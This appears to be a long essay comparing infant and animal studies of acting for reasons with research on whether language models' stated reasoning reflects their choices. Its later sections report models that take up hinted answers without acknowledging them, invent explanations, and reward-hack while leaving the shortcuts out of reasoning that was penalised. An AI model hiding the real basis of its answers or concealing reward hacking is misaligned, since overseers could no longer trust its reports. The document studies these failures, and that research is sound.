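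Two of the original researchers came to a similar view. In *Beyond rational imitation*, Király, Csibra and Gergely concede that their first explanation made the appeal to rationality essentially unfalsifiable. They now think that infants treat the demonstration as a lesson. When an adult looks at an infant, talks to her and then does something odd, the infant assumes that this is how it should be done, much as children learn to eat with a fork although fingers are easier. If the adult's hands are full, that explains why the adult used her head, so the infant learns only that touching the lamp lights it. In their new experiment, 14-month-olds copied the head movement only when the adult had communicated with them.

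Bekkering, one of the original researchers, helped develop a different explanation. Infants put their hands on the table to steady themselves when they bend forward, so they may find it easier to copy an adult whose hands are also on the table. This doesn't fit the finding that infants who had got used to the blanket copied an adult whose hands they couldn't see.

The effect may also be fragile. Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, tested 63 children and found no difference between those who saw free hands and those who saw covered hands. Twelve of the 26 in the first group used their heads, as did 17 of the 37 in the second. A difference as large as the original should have shown up in a group of this size. The experimenters didn't pretend to be cold, which may have made the reason for the blanket harder to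 understand, although an earlier study had found the effect in 12-month-olds without a spoken explanation.

The head movement is therefore poor evidence that infants assess reasons. In the 2002 experiment, every infant also pressed the lamp by hand, which nobody had shown them. This less famous result is better evidence about whether infants have reasons at all, because some of them used both head and hand to the same end, as Hurley requires. However, they may have used their hands only because 14-month-olds touch most things.

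### Finding something by where it isn't

To act on the fact that the gate is shut, the dog at the gate must be able to treat one thing as ruling out another. Psychologists have tested this ability in infants with reasoning by elimination, where a toy is in one of two places and, if it isn't in one, it must be in the other.

In *Precursors of logical reasoning in preverbal human infants* (2018), Cesana-Arlotti, Martín and colleagues showed films to infants of 12 and 19 months. In one film, an umbrella and a doll with identical tops go behind a screen. A cup scoops up one of them with only its top showing, so the infant can't tell which it is. The screen then drops to reveal the umbrella, so the cup must hold the doll. The 19-month-olds looked for an average of 10.5 seconds when the cup turned out to hold an umbrella and 7.7 seconds when it held the doll. For the 12-month-olds, the averages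 were 7.6 and 6.2 seconds.

A second version checked whether the infants had just found it odd to see the same object twice in a row. The umbrella came out from behind the screen and went back, and then either the umbrella or the doll came out. This time the doll was the impossible outcome, because it should have been in the cup, and both age groups looked at it longer. The researchers also compared this film with one in which infants could see from the start what the cup had scooped up. At the moment when an inference would help, the infants' pupils widened more if they didn't already know what was in the cup. They also shifted their gaze to the cup on 71% of trials when they didn't know, compared with 50% when they did. Adults showed a similar pattern. In a later study, *Infants recruit logic to learn about the social world*, infants appeared to use the same kind of inference to learn which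 object someone preferred.

Jasbi, Bohn and colleagues (2019), in *Comment on Cesana-Arlotti et al. (2018)*, point out that infants could do all this just by keeping track of objects. An infant remembers that there was one umbrella and one doll. Once she sees where the umbrella is, one object and one place are left unmatched, so she matches them. She can do this without ever considering, and then ruling out, that the umbrella is in the cup. The matching would take some effort at the same moment as ruling out a possibility would, so it could also explain the wider pupils. Jasbi and colleagues add that the shift of gaze was not significant in the 12-month-olds alone.

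A simple search task avoids this problem because it involves only one object. In *The emergence of reasoning by the disjunctive syllogism in early childhood*, Mody and Carey (2016) hid a ball in one of two buckets behind a screen, then turned the empty bucket upside down, shook it and showed the child the inside. Children aged 23 months went to the other bucket on about 79% of trials.

Younger infants did much worse. Feiman, Mody and Carey (2022), in *The development of reasoning by exclusion in infancy*, found that about half the time, infants of 14 and 17 months went to the bucket they had just seen was empty. When the experimenter handled both buckets, so that the empty one no longer got all the attention, 17-month-olds chose correctly on 69% of trials, but 15-month-olds did so on only 49.5%. The 15-month-olds found the toy 72% of the time when they could see which bucket it was heading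 for, so they hadn't forgotten it or lost interest.

Feiman and colleagues also used a toy that lit up when an experimenter put two blocks on it together, but not when she put on one of them alone. At 19 months, children tried the other block on 65% of trials. In both tasks, success was unreliable at 17 months and reliable by 20. This makes it doubtful that the 12-month-olds watching the films were reasoning by elimination, since 15-month-olds couldn't use it to find a toy. Infants may show in where they look that they have drawn a conclusion before they can act on it, but the conclusion isn't a reason for acting until it affects what they do.

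A child can avoid an empty bucket just by treating "empty" as incompatible with "the ball is in there", without taking the extra step of becoming surer that the ball is in the other bucket. To test for this step, Mody and Carey hid one sticker in a pair of cups and a second sticker in another pair, then showed children that one cup was empty. The other cup in that pair must hold a sticker, while each cup in the remaining pair has only an even chance of holding one. Two-and-a-half-year-olds chose the certain cup on 36% of trials, about what they would get by picking at random from the three remaining cups. Three-year-olds chose it on 58%, four-year-olds on 64% and five-year-olds on 76%.

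The age of success depends partly on what counts as guessing. A child who first picks a side at random and then avoids the empty cup will choose the certain cup half the time, and 58% is only slightly better. This may be why Feiman and colleagues later put the age of success at four. But *A Continuity in Logical Development* (Cesana-Arlotti and Halberda, 2024) reports that 36 toddlers aged 2.3 to 3.2 years considered and rejected alternatives when learning new words, learning facts about a person and working out who had won a race. If so, their reasoning was not bound to a single context in Hurley's sense. A preprint, *Three-Year-Old Children Can Reason via Disjunctive Syllogism*, describes 73 three-year-olds who reliably chose a gumball machine that was certain to deliver the right gumball over one that only might.

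According to the preprint, this ability develops before children understand words for logical concepts. This may well be true, since Mody and Carey report that children start to say "or" at about three. But a three-year-old who doesn't yet say "or" can say many other things, and a lingualist could credit her success to the language she already has. Animals are better evidence. In a 2004 study by Josep Call, apes that saw that one cup was empty chose the other almost every time, from the first trial. So avoiding what one has seen to be empty doesn't require language, even if language helps human infants start doing it.

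There is much less evidence that animals take the extra step. Watson and colleagues let dogs and children search behind three screens for a reward. After finding nothing behind the first two, the children, who were four to six years old, sped up on the way to the third, as if they now knew where the reward was. The dogs slowed down, as if they were losing hope.

### Tired of a cartoon

A child who finds hidden toys is not acting for reasons if what she does has no connection with what she wants. The devaluation test, which rats pass after tasting the spoiled sugar again, checks for this connection. In 2008, Ulrike Klossek, James Russell and Anthony Dickinson adapted it for children between one and four, who touched pictures of butterflies on a screen to play clips from different cartoons. The experimenters then showed one cartoon repeatedly until the children were tired of it. During the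 test, touching the butterflies played no clips, so the children had to remember which butterfly had played which cartoon.

Medical Xpress (2008) reports that the older children now touched the butterfly that used to play the fresher cartoon, and the younger ones didn't. Children of all ages liked the fresher cartoon better, and the younger ones had learned to touch the butterflies, but they didn't use their preference to choose which butterfly to touch. The ability to do this seems to appear sometime after the second birthday.

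Rats do something similar without language, so it would be strange to conclude that children need language for this. The result also doesn't show that one-year-olds can't do it, because a child who has forgotten which butterfly plays which cartoon will touch either one, even if she can connect actions with wants. The experimenters could check whether the children had forgotten by reminding them just before the test.

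Training matters as well as age. Klossek, Yu and Dickinson (2011), in *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children*, taught three- and four-year-olds two actions that each played a different cartoon. Children who had learned the actions together, choosing between them, later favoured the one for the cartoon they still liked, but children who had learned them one at a time did not. The children who failed were old enough to pass, so their failure doesn't show that they lacked the ability. The same may be true of some of the younger children in the earlier study.

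### Pointing at the chocolate

James Russell, who worked on the cartoon experiment, also devised the windows task, which Hurley compares with Sheba's trouble with sweets. Very young children keep pointing at the box with the chocolate, even though they get only what is in the other box, which is empty. Like Sheba, they may lack the reason to point at the empty box, or they may have it but be unable to stop themselves from pointing at the chocolate.

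Three-year-olds do better with a dial. They may have known what to do all along and only needed help to hold back, but Hurley could call the dial a scaffold, like Sheba's numerals. The improvement fits both explanations, so making a task easier is not enough to show which is right.

The bucket experiments are more informative because they change one demand at a time. Infants of 14 and 17 months both did no better than chance when the experimenter handled only the empty bucket. From this alone, anyone would think they had the same problem. But the 17-month-olds improved when the experimenter handled both buckets, although they still had to reason by elimination. They could apparently rule out a bucket, but had trouble turning away from it. Infants of 15 months improved only when they no longer had to rule anything out, so they seem to have lacked the inference itself. (The comparison isn't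 perfect, because seeing where the toy is going may also make it easier to ignore the other bucket.)

A similar control would help with the windows task. The experimenter could put chocolate in the blue box and tell the child to point to the red one. A child who can do this can resist pointing at chocolate. If she still points at the chocolate in the windows task, where doing so means losing it, she probably hasn't understood how to get it.

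How much this matters depends on the account of reasons. For Hurley, a child who knows the trick but can't stop herself has a reason to point at the empty box, even though she doesn't act on it. Korsgaard and McDowell might not grant this, since a child who can never hold back from pointing at chocolate can't yet step back from her inclinations. But adults also finish bags of crisps they had decided not to finish, so one failure to hold back doesn't show that someone lacks the ability.

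### Reasons before speech

In *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argues that children have reasons before they can speak. Adults can ask whether what they took to be a good reason really is one, but nobody can evaluate reasons without having some. A small child already wants things and does one thing in order to get another, as dolphins and chimpanzees do. When she learns to speak, she begins to evaluate reasons of this kind.

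Glock makes a similar point in his regress reply, but MacIntyre says more about how the change happens. A child has to learn from the people she depends on how to stand back from her desires, imagine different futures for herself, and ask whether her reasons are good enough. At first she wants to please these people, and they have to teach her that doing what is best is not the same as pleasing them. MacIntyre thinks that philosophers who start from independent adults overlook both this dependence and what people share with other animals.

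A lingualist could explain the same years differently. Parents attribute reasons to infants long before infants have any. They say "You want the ball because it's bouncy, don't you?" to a baby who is only waving an arm. On this view, the child gradually acquires reasons and the ability to discuss them together, by being treated as someone who already has reasons. But this can't be the whole explanation, since many people talk to their dogs the same way for years and the dogs never learn to reply. A child must bring something to these conversations that a dog doesn't, though it need not be the ability to act for reasons.

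The experiments give MacIntyre only limited support. He needs children to act for reasons before they speak, but the clearest successes come at around 20 months on elimination tasks and after age two on devaluation tasks, when most children have begun to talk. The apes that avoid the empty cup and the rats that press less for spoiled sugar help him more, because they show that these abilities can exist without language. It is therefore at least possible for a child to have them first and learn to talk about them later. Boyle could still deny that a speaking child evaluates the same kind of reason that moved her before she spoke, if learning to reason has changed what it is for her to want something.

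Keil compares a child's first deliberation to the onset of baldness, and thinks that gradual development doesn't favour either side. He quotes Wittgenstein's remark that "Light dawns gradually over the whole", and holds that the start and end of a process can differ enormously even if each step between them is too slight to notice. He thinks it is too easy to invent words like "proto-deliberation" for the steps in between. Our vocabulary for minds suits adults, so everyone has trouble describing a child who is only partway to deliberating.

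This is a good answer to anyone who argues that infants must have reasons because they turn into adults by small steps. It doesn't answer MacIntyre, whose argument is about what has to come first. Baldness is also a slightly misleading comparison, because hair thins along a single scale, while children seem to acquire several different abilities at different ages. A child of 20 months who can rule out an empty bucket, but doesn't yet let her boredom with a cartoon affect which butterfly she touches, has one of these abilities and seems to lack another.

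Philosophers who disagree about what acting for a reason requires will also disagree about when it begins, even if they accept that every boundary is vague. Glock requires a creature's actions to depend on both what it believes and what it wants. By that standard, a rat that presses a lever less often for sugar it has learned to dislike acts for a reason, while the youngest children in the cartoon experiment may not have done so when they touched the butterflies. Korsgaard would place the beginning later, when a child can ask whether wanting the chocolate is a good enough reason to point at it.

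## Whether the reasons language models state explain their choices

To find out what a rat or a toddler acts on, experimenters change something in its situation and see whether its behaviour changes. Researchers do the same with language models, but a model can also say why it chose as it did, so they can compare its stated reason with what the experiment shows. Suppose the model that picked a hotel "because it is near the station" turns out to pick whichever hotel comes first, however the traveller shuffles the list. The hotel may well be near the station, but that doesn't explain the choice. (Whether the model then had no reason at all is a separate question.)

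### Reasoning before the answer and explaining after it

If a language model recommends a hotel and the traveller then asks why, the model's explanation comes too late to have affected the choice. It could still be accurate, just as a person can truthfully say the next morning why she skipped dinner. But many models also write out reasoning before they answer, and this can help produce the answer. If a model has written that the traveller has an early train, those words are part of its input when it names a hotel.

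The reasoning a model writes may still make no difference to its answer. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues cut short the reasoning of Claude models, put mistakes into it or paraphrased it, and checked whether the answers changed. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that how much the answers depended on the reasoning varied a good deal from task to task. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) describes work by Boppana and colleagues, who examined models' internal activity and found that models often settle on an answer early and then, before stating it, write more reasoning that does little to produce it.

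Researchers call a model's stated reasoning *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer. They can't tell this from the text alone, however sensible it sounds, so they need cases where they know at least one cause of the answer. They usually create these cases by supplying a cause themselves.

### Adding a cue

In the basic experiment, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a cue that points to a different answer, for example that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to B, since the cue had no visible effect in the others. They then count how often the model's reasoning in those cases mentions the professor.

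Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models worked examples whose correct answers followed a pattern, or told them that a supposedly knowledgeable person had given a particular answer. The models' answers shifted towards those suggested by these cues, but their written reasoning didn't mention the cues.

Developers then began to train models to reason at length. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested two such models with six kinds of cue, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the cue tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions. When further training led models to exploit cues more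 often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the experiment on twelve models whose weights anyone can download, several of them released around the start of 2026. The models answered 498 questions, mostly at university level or above, with the same six kinds of cue. Besides the professor, these included a claim that the model had chosen B in an earlier conversation, a tag that gave B as the answer key, a note that the automatic grader expected B, and a statement that someone had got the answer by breaking into a database. For the sixth cue, Young added no text and only reordered the options so that the wrong answer came first. Every cue pointed to a wrong answer.

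The models switched to the cued answer 10,276 times. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning in each case relied on the cue or merely mentioned it, and found that the models openly acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Young found that the rate had almost no relation to a model's size and depended more on the kind of cue. The models acknowledged the stolen answer in 79.4% of the cases where they switched to it, the professor's in 53.9%, and their own supposed earlier answer in 35.5%.

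Some of the switches may have had nothing to do with the cue. A model that is unsure of an answer can change it just because the wording changed, and then there is no influence to report. This matters most for the claim about an earlier conversation, which changed only 650 of the 5,976 answers it could have changed. Reordering the options changed only 186, which gives a rough idea of how many switches to expect by chance. That many chance switches would make up 29% of the 650, but the reasoning failed to acknowledge the cue in 64.5% of them. Chance probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they are, but it can't explain most of the failures to acknowledge the cue.

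The percentages also depend heavily on the method used to count acknowledgements. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the cue in 74.8% of cases in Young's experiment, almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that the new cues were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4's judgements with those of a second method, which looked for key phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of models. The second method classed as faithful 883 responses to the professor that Claude Sonnet 4 had rejected, while Claude Sonnet 4 accepted only two that the second method rejected. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the twelve models by one method and seventh by the other.

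A model may write that the professor favours B and that it will work the problem out for itself, then reach B by an argument it would not otherwise have given. This response mentions the professor but doesn't acknowledge that the professor made a difference. A human reader would also have trouble classifying it. Comparing percentages from different papers is therefore unwise, as is treating the difference between 25% and 75% as a sign of progress. But by both methods, all twelve models sometimes switched to the cued answer without acknowledging why.

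Most users read only the answer, which is even less informative. Young used a simple keyword search to examine 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer that the cue suggested. Models mentioned the cue only in their reasoning in 55.4% of these cases, in both the reasoning and the answer in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the cue in its reasoning 93% of the time, but in none of its 819 answers.

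These figures probably overstate the contrast a little, because some of the keywords, such as "consistent" and "source", can appear in any long stretch of reasoning. Young's description of the models as suppressing what they know goes further than the evidence, because the models were asked to select an answer, not to explain why they selected it. A pupil who copies a neighbour's answer on a multiple-choice test also leaves out where it came from, but the test has no space for that information.

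### Leaving out a cause and inventing one

Suppose a woman says she chose a restaurant for its fish. She doesn't mention that she looked at the menu because a friend recommended the restaurant. Her explanation is incomplete, but the fish did help persuade her. If she had booked on her friend's word without looking at the menu, her explanation would be made up. Counting how often explanations mention a cue, such as the friend's recommendation, can't distinguish these cases, because she leaves it out of both.

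Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that many researchers have mistaken incomplete reasoning for unfaithful reasoning. They ran the usual experiment on three fairly small models and found, as others had, that when a cue switched a model's answer, the reasoning failed to mention the cue at least 80% of the time. In one of their further tests, they replaced all of this supposedly unfaithful reasoning with three dots. If the model still gave the same answer, the reasoning had contributed nothing. The answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, and about 60% of the time in one.

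In another test, the researchers trained the model to unlearn a single step of its reasoning, then asked the question again without letting it reason in writing. If the answer changed, the step had stated something the model was relying on. For one model, Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the pieces of reasoning they could test this way contained such a step, whatever the cue or set of questions.

Zaman and Srivastava also used causal mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a cue into the part that reaches the answer through the written reasoning and the part that doesn't. They found that reasoning can carry some of the effect even when it never mentions the cue. For instance, the professor's opinion might lead a model to write a one-sided argument for B, which might then lead it to answer B. The argument would then help explain the answer, even though it leaves out the opinion that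 prompted it.

This is a good objection to the view that written reasoning is only decoration, but it is less reassuring to someone who has to rely on the reasoning. The model chose a different answer when nobody mentioned a professor. Yet a reader who sees a one-sided argument for B, with no mention of the professor, will naturally suppose that the model would have chosen B anyway.

The same paper tries to show that models leave out the cue because they have to be selective. If so, a model that gets several attempts should mention the cue in some of them. With the professor as the cue, the small model Gemma-3-4B had nearly a 90% chance of mentioning him at least once in sixteen attempts. But a model could reach that figure while rarely mentioning him. If it did so in just 13% of its attempts, and the attempts were independent, its chance of mentioning him at least once in sixteen would be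 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. The other two models stayed below 50%, and extra attempts made little difference when the cue was a tag or a set of black squares beside the suggested answers. Selectivity may therefore explain some of the omissions when the cue is a professor, but it doesn't seem to explain those involving tags and squares.

We can show that a model has invented a reason only if we know more about what led to its choice. Another experiment comes closer to this by inserting the reason into the model's own reasoning.

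### Putting words into the reasoning

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Einstein appeared more than 99% of the time. The researchers then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. In the mild version, the sentence said to avoid Einstein because pseudoscientific groups and propagandists had exploited his name. In the extreme version, it said to avoid him because he was human and the writer hated humans.

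They used fifty questions of this kind, each with one item that the models almost always listed, and collected 100 answers per question from each model in each condition. DeepSeek-R1 still included the usual item 26% of the time after the extreme sentence and 44% of the time after the mild one. Two Qwen models included it less than 15% of the time in either condition. Because the questions had not changed, the inserted sentences must have caused the drop. This is clear evidence that reasoning written before an answer *can* help cause it, but weaker evidence about what ordinary reasoning does, since models don't usually encounter a direct instruction to leave out an item such as Einstein.

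The researchers next asked each model why it had left the item out. Qwen3-8B gave the inserted reason 14% of the time when it was mild and 1% when it was extreme. The figures were 35% and 5% for DeepSeek-R1, and 71% and 18% for the much larger Qwen3-235B. When the models didn't give the inserted reason, they usually gave another one instead of saying they didn't know. They said, for example, that Einstein would overshadow other scientists who deserved a mention, or that they had wanted a range of fields. The inserted sentence had already ruled Einstein out on other grounds, so the models seem to have invented these reasons and not just omitted the real one.

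The rates reported for DeepSeek-R1 may be too low. Hao and colleagues report asking follow-up questions about all 30,000 answers, apparently including those that had kept the usual item and so had nothing to explain. If we count only the answers that left it out, DeepSeek-R1 could have given the mild reason in as many as 63% of cases, but its rate for the extreme reason would rise only to about 7%.

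Qwen3-235B usually repeated the mild reasons inserted into its reasoning, so it was evidently able to report inserted reasons. The extreme reasons differed in how they would sound. Developers train models not to express hatred of humanity, and a model with that training might well give a more presentable explanation when its reasoning contains a hateful one. Hao and colleagues go further and say that the models conceal the influence of the inserted reasons. They found that directions in the network they associate with flattery and deception were strongly active while the models made up explanations. This is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the models intended to deceive anyone. It is also a little unfair to expect a model to acknowledge a reason that someone else wrote for it.

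### A penalty on what a model writes

Google has described a case in which training changed what a model wrote about its own behaviour (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Developers often train models by rewarding them for completing tasks, and a model can sometimes earn the reward through a shortcut, such as writing a program that passes the tests without solving the problem, which is known as *reward hacking*. In this training run, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well, so the model could lose reward for writing about a shortcut as well as for taking one.

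The run was small and did not feed into any model that Google released. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes its results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, features of the model's solutions that go with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the same period, so anyone who looked only at that figure would have thought the penalty was working.

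A rough calculation shows what this means. Out of every 100 shortcuts at the start, the model mentioned about 89 and was silent about 11. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, there would be 126 at the end, of which it mentioned about 80 and was silent about 46. The silent ones would have quadrupled, while the open ones hardly fell. (The 26% refers to signs of hacking, which may not rise exactly in step with hacking itself.)

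In a comparable run, Google excluded the reasoning from the penalty, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. So the pressure on the reasoning probably made the model write about them less. This is to be expected, because a penalty on certain words favours any change that removes them. The model could give up shortcuts, or it could keep using them for the reward and leave them out of its reasoning.

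This one small run shows that a model can write less about doing something while doing it just as much or more, but not how large the effect would be elsewhere. It also doesn't show that training a model's statements always makes them less accurate, because the penalty didn't depend on whether the statements were true. Training that rewards true statements might have the opposite effect, but the trainers would need to know which statements are true.

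### Models that report what they prefer

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett (2025) gave models random preferences so that the true basis for their choices would be known. A follow-up paper, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026), uses the same design. A model learns to choose on behalf of invented characters, such as Gregor Samsa, who is shopping for a washing machine. Each machine has five attributes, including noise and price, and Gregor's preferences give each attribute a weight. The training examples show only which of two machines he picks, not the weights.

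The right choice is the option with the highest total after each attribute is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and multiplied by its weight. Suppose there are only two attributes and, to use invented numbers, Gregor's weight is −2 for noise and +1 for capacity. A machine that scores 0.5 for noise and 0.9 for capacity gets −1 + 0.9 = −0.1. A quieter, smaller one that scores 0.2 and 0.4 gets −0.4 + 0.4 = 0, so Gregor takes the second. After many such examples, the researchers infer the model's weights from its choices. In a separate conversation, where the model can't see those choices, they ask it how much Gregor cares about each attribute.

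This is a better test than asking a model why it likes quiet washing machines, because the weights were generated at random and can't be guessed from what sounds sensible. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) gives correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 between what Plunkett's two models reported and the weights behind their choices, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Models without the training could only guess, and their correlations were 0.10 and −0.01.

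Plunkett then trained the models on examples of accurate reports, and their own reports became more accurate. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75 for kinds of choice that the examples had not covered, and from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70 for preferences the models had before any of Plunkett's training. In Google's run, by contrast, the pressure on the model's words had nothing to do with their accuracy, and the words became a worse guide to what it did.

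A report can be accurate without coming from the process it describes. For example, you may know that you are bad-tempered before breakfast only because your family has told you. *Can LLMs Introspect?* points out that Plunkett's models might likewise have stored a fact about their preferences during training and looked it up when asked, without monitoring how they choose. Atkinson and colleagues therefore distinguish accurate reports from those that are also *grounded*, meaning that they arise from the process they describe.

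They first found that a model can learn to choose well long before it can report well. Early in training, the choices of a model with 32 billion weights had a correlation of 0.82 with the preferences they were teaching it, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. Later, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Smaller models in the same family learned to choose about equally well but never learned to report well. Two of them gave reports that were somewhat negatively correlated with their choices.

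To look for grounding, the researchers taught new characters to 32 pairs of models. The two models in each pair saw the same examples, but one started from the early stage of training and the other from the late stage. Both chose well, but only the late-stage model reported accurately. The researchers then estimated how much each newly trained component contributed to the model's choices and how much to its reports. If the same components contribute to both, the two patterns should be similar. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns, the average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the others.

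In the accurate models, the contributions to both tasks also peaked at the same layer, the 38th of 64. In the inaccurate ones, the contributions to choosing peaked eleven layers later. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model can put a preference into words only if the preference is stored early enough for the parts of the model that produce the words to use it. In support of this, they found that a model with 14 billion weights that had failed to learn to report did much better when they trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers, which forced it to store the preferences early.

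A similarity of 0.34 is far below 1, and weights for five attributes of a washing machine are much simpler than most reasons. Even so, these experiments count against the idea that whatever a model says about its choices is made up afterwards, because some reports match the choices, and in some models the reports and choices seem to have a common source.

The evidence from other kinds of self-report is also mixed. Models trained into a habit can sometimes describe it, but *Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls this ability unreliable without further training. In 2025 Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a particular concept into a model and asked whether it noticed anything. Sometimes it did and could name the concept. Fenoglio's *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) reports that Lindsey found the ability limited and highly dependent on context. It also notes that researchers disagree about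 whether any of this counts as introspection. Some require that the state cause the report, some that the model know more about itself than an outsider could infer, and some only that its reports be reliable. The late-stage model with 32 billion weights meets the last standard quite well in its reports about washing machines.

### People who explain their choices

People also give reasons that don't explain what they did. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked why, they talked about the stockings and never mentioned position, and nearly all of them denied that position could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their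 choices using general ideas about what makes people choose things, much as an onlooker would.

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenters used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by citing a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. Johansson and Hall call this *choice blindness*.

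Critics have questioned how much these results show. The position of the stockings may have influenced the shoppers' choice by influencing their judgement. If they looked from left to right and each pair seemed at least as good as the last, they would prefer the final pair, and "it seemed the best made" would be an honest account of their thinking. The position would then be an explanatory reason for the choice but not their motivating reason. This case resembles that of the model that writes a one-sided argument after hearing what a professor thinks.

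The swapped photographs show that people can sincerely explain a choice they never made. They may still be right about why they made their actual choices, especially when these matter more to them than picking a stranger's face. The result also depends on how people are questioned. In 2013 Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment, but for some choices an interviewer first helped people recall in detail how they had decided. For those choices, people detected the swap 80% of the time.

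Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report quite accurately what they are attending to if they think aloud during a task, but start to guess when someone asks them afterwards why they acted as they did. Thinking aloud is a close human equivalent of a model's written reasoning, but the people in such studies are not graded on what they say, whereas developers reward models for the answers their reasoning leads to. Schoolchildren who have to show their working are perhaps a closer comparison, because some of them get the answer from a friend and then write working that fits it.

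## What each account implies for language models

A pupil who copies a friend's answer and writes working to fit it has given a false account of where the answer came from. But she still had a reason for writing that answer, namely that her friend is good at maths. Likewise, if a language model's stated reason doesn't explain its choice, that wasn't its motivating reason, but it may have had another.

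If dogs act for reasons, a system can have reasons without stating any, and it doesn't lose a reason by stating the wrong one. Fluency doesn't prove that a model acts for reasons, so we should at first set aside the model's statement and look at what its choice depends on.

### A hundred pairs of hotels

Suppose we write 100 requests from travellers who are short of money, are arriving by train and want help choosing between two hotels. The hotels differ in price and in distance from the station, and the cheaper one is also the nearer one about half the time. We put each request to each of two models twice, changing one thing the second time, and count how many of the 100 pairs for each model contain answers that recommend different hotels. In both models' answers, the reason given for the choice is nearly always that the hotel is near the station.

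| What changes the second time | Model that follows the list | Model that follows the price |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 |
| The two hotels swap distances | 6 | 7 |
| The two hotels swap places in the list | 83 | 5 |
| The two hotels swap prices | 5 | 79 |

The top row is included because models usually pick their words partly at random, so a few answers change by chance. Swapping the distances changes hardly any more answers than that, so both models' stated reasons are false.

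The model that follows the list mostly picks whichever hotel comes first. The order seems to be an explanatory reason for its choices but not a motivating one, in the way that oversleeping explains why someone missed a lecture (an example from *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*). But travellers may tend to list their favourite first, and the model could be taking the order as a hint. We could test this by telling it that the list is in random order. If the order still affected its choices, we would have good grounds for explaining them in non-rational terms. *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI* (Browning and Theunissen 2026) compares deciding whether to explain a choice this way to a decision that social scientists face when a practice in another culture makes no sense to them.

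The model that follows the price gives an equally false explanation, but a low price does favour a hotel for a traveller with little money. The model is like a diner who orders a wine because it is the cheapest but says that it goes well with fish. So only the model that follows the list gives us grounds for thinking that it had no reason for its choices.

A true explanation wouldn't settle whether a model acted for a reason either. A ten-line program could pick the option with the smaller distance and print "It is near the station". Its choice would change in all 100 pairs when the distances were swapped, and its explanation would be correct every time, but hardly anyone would say that it acted for a reason. The philosophical accounts disagree about what the program lacks.

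### Beliefs and wants

For Davidson, the program lacks a belief and a want that together cause its choice. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein consider whether language models have beliefs or wants. Some of their best evidence that models represent things comes from Othello-GPT, a small model that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A separate, simpler network could classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's internal activity, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers altered that activity to represent a different position, the model's next moves changed accordingly. So its moves depended on an internal record of the board, although later work suggests that this record is a patchwork of many local rules.

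For an interpretationist like Davidson, beliefs and wants come as a pair, so a model that keeps track of a board doesn't have beliefs unless it also wants something, such as to win. Models that write software are the most promising candidates for having both. They divide a task into parts, write code, run tests and try something else when the tests fail, and it is natural to say that such a model wants the program to work and believes that it doesn't yet. But their goals come from a user's instructions, many start each session with no memory of the last, and a small change of wording can greatly change what a model does. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and wants, and they leave the question open.

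They suggest two replies. The first is that each conversation may produce a new agent with its own beliefs and wants. Our hotel requests would then compare pairs of agents rather than one agent in two situations. This would do little harm to the comparison, because the two agents in each pair start out identical, which no experimenter can arrange with dogs. The second is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the variation. This is harder to test, because almost anything a model writes could be an attempt to please someone.

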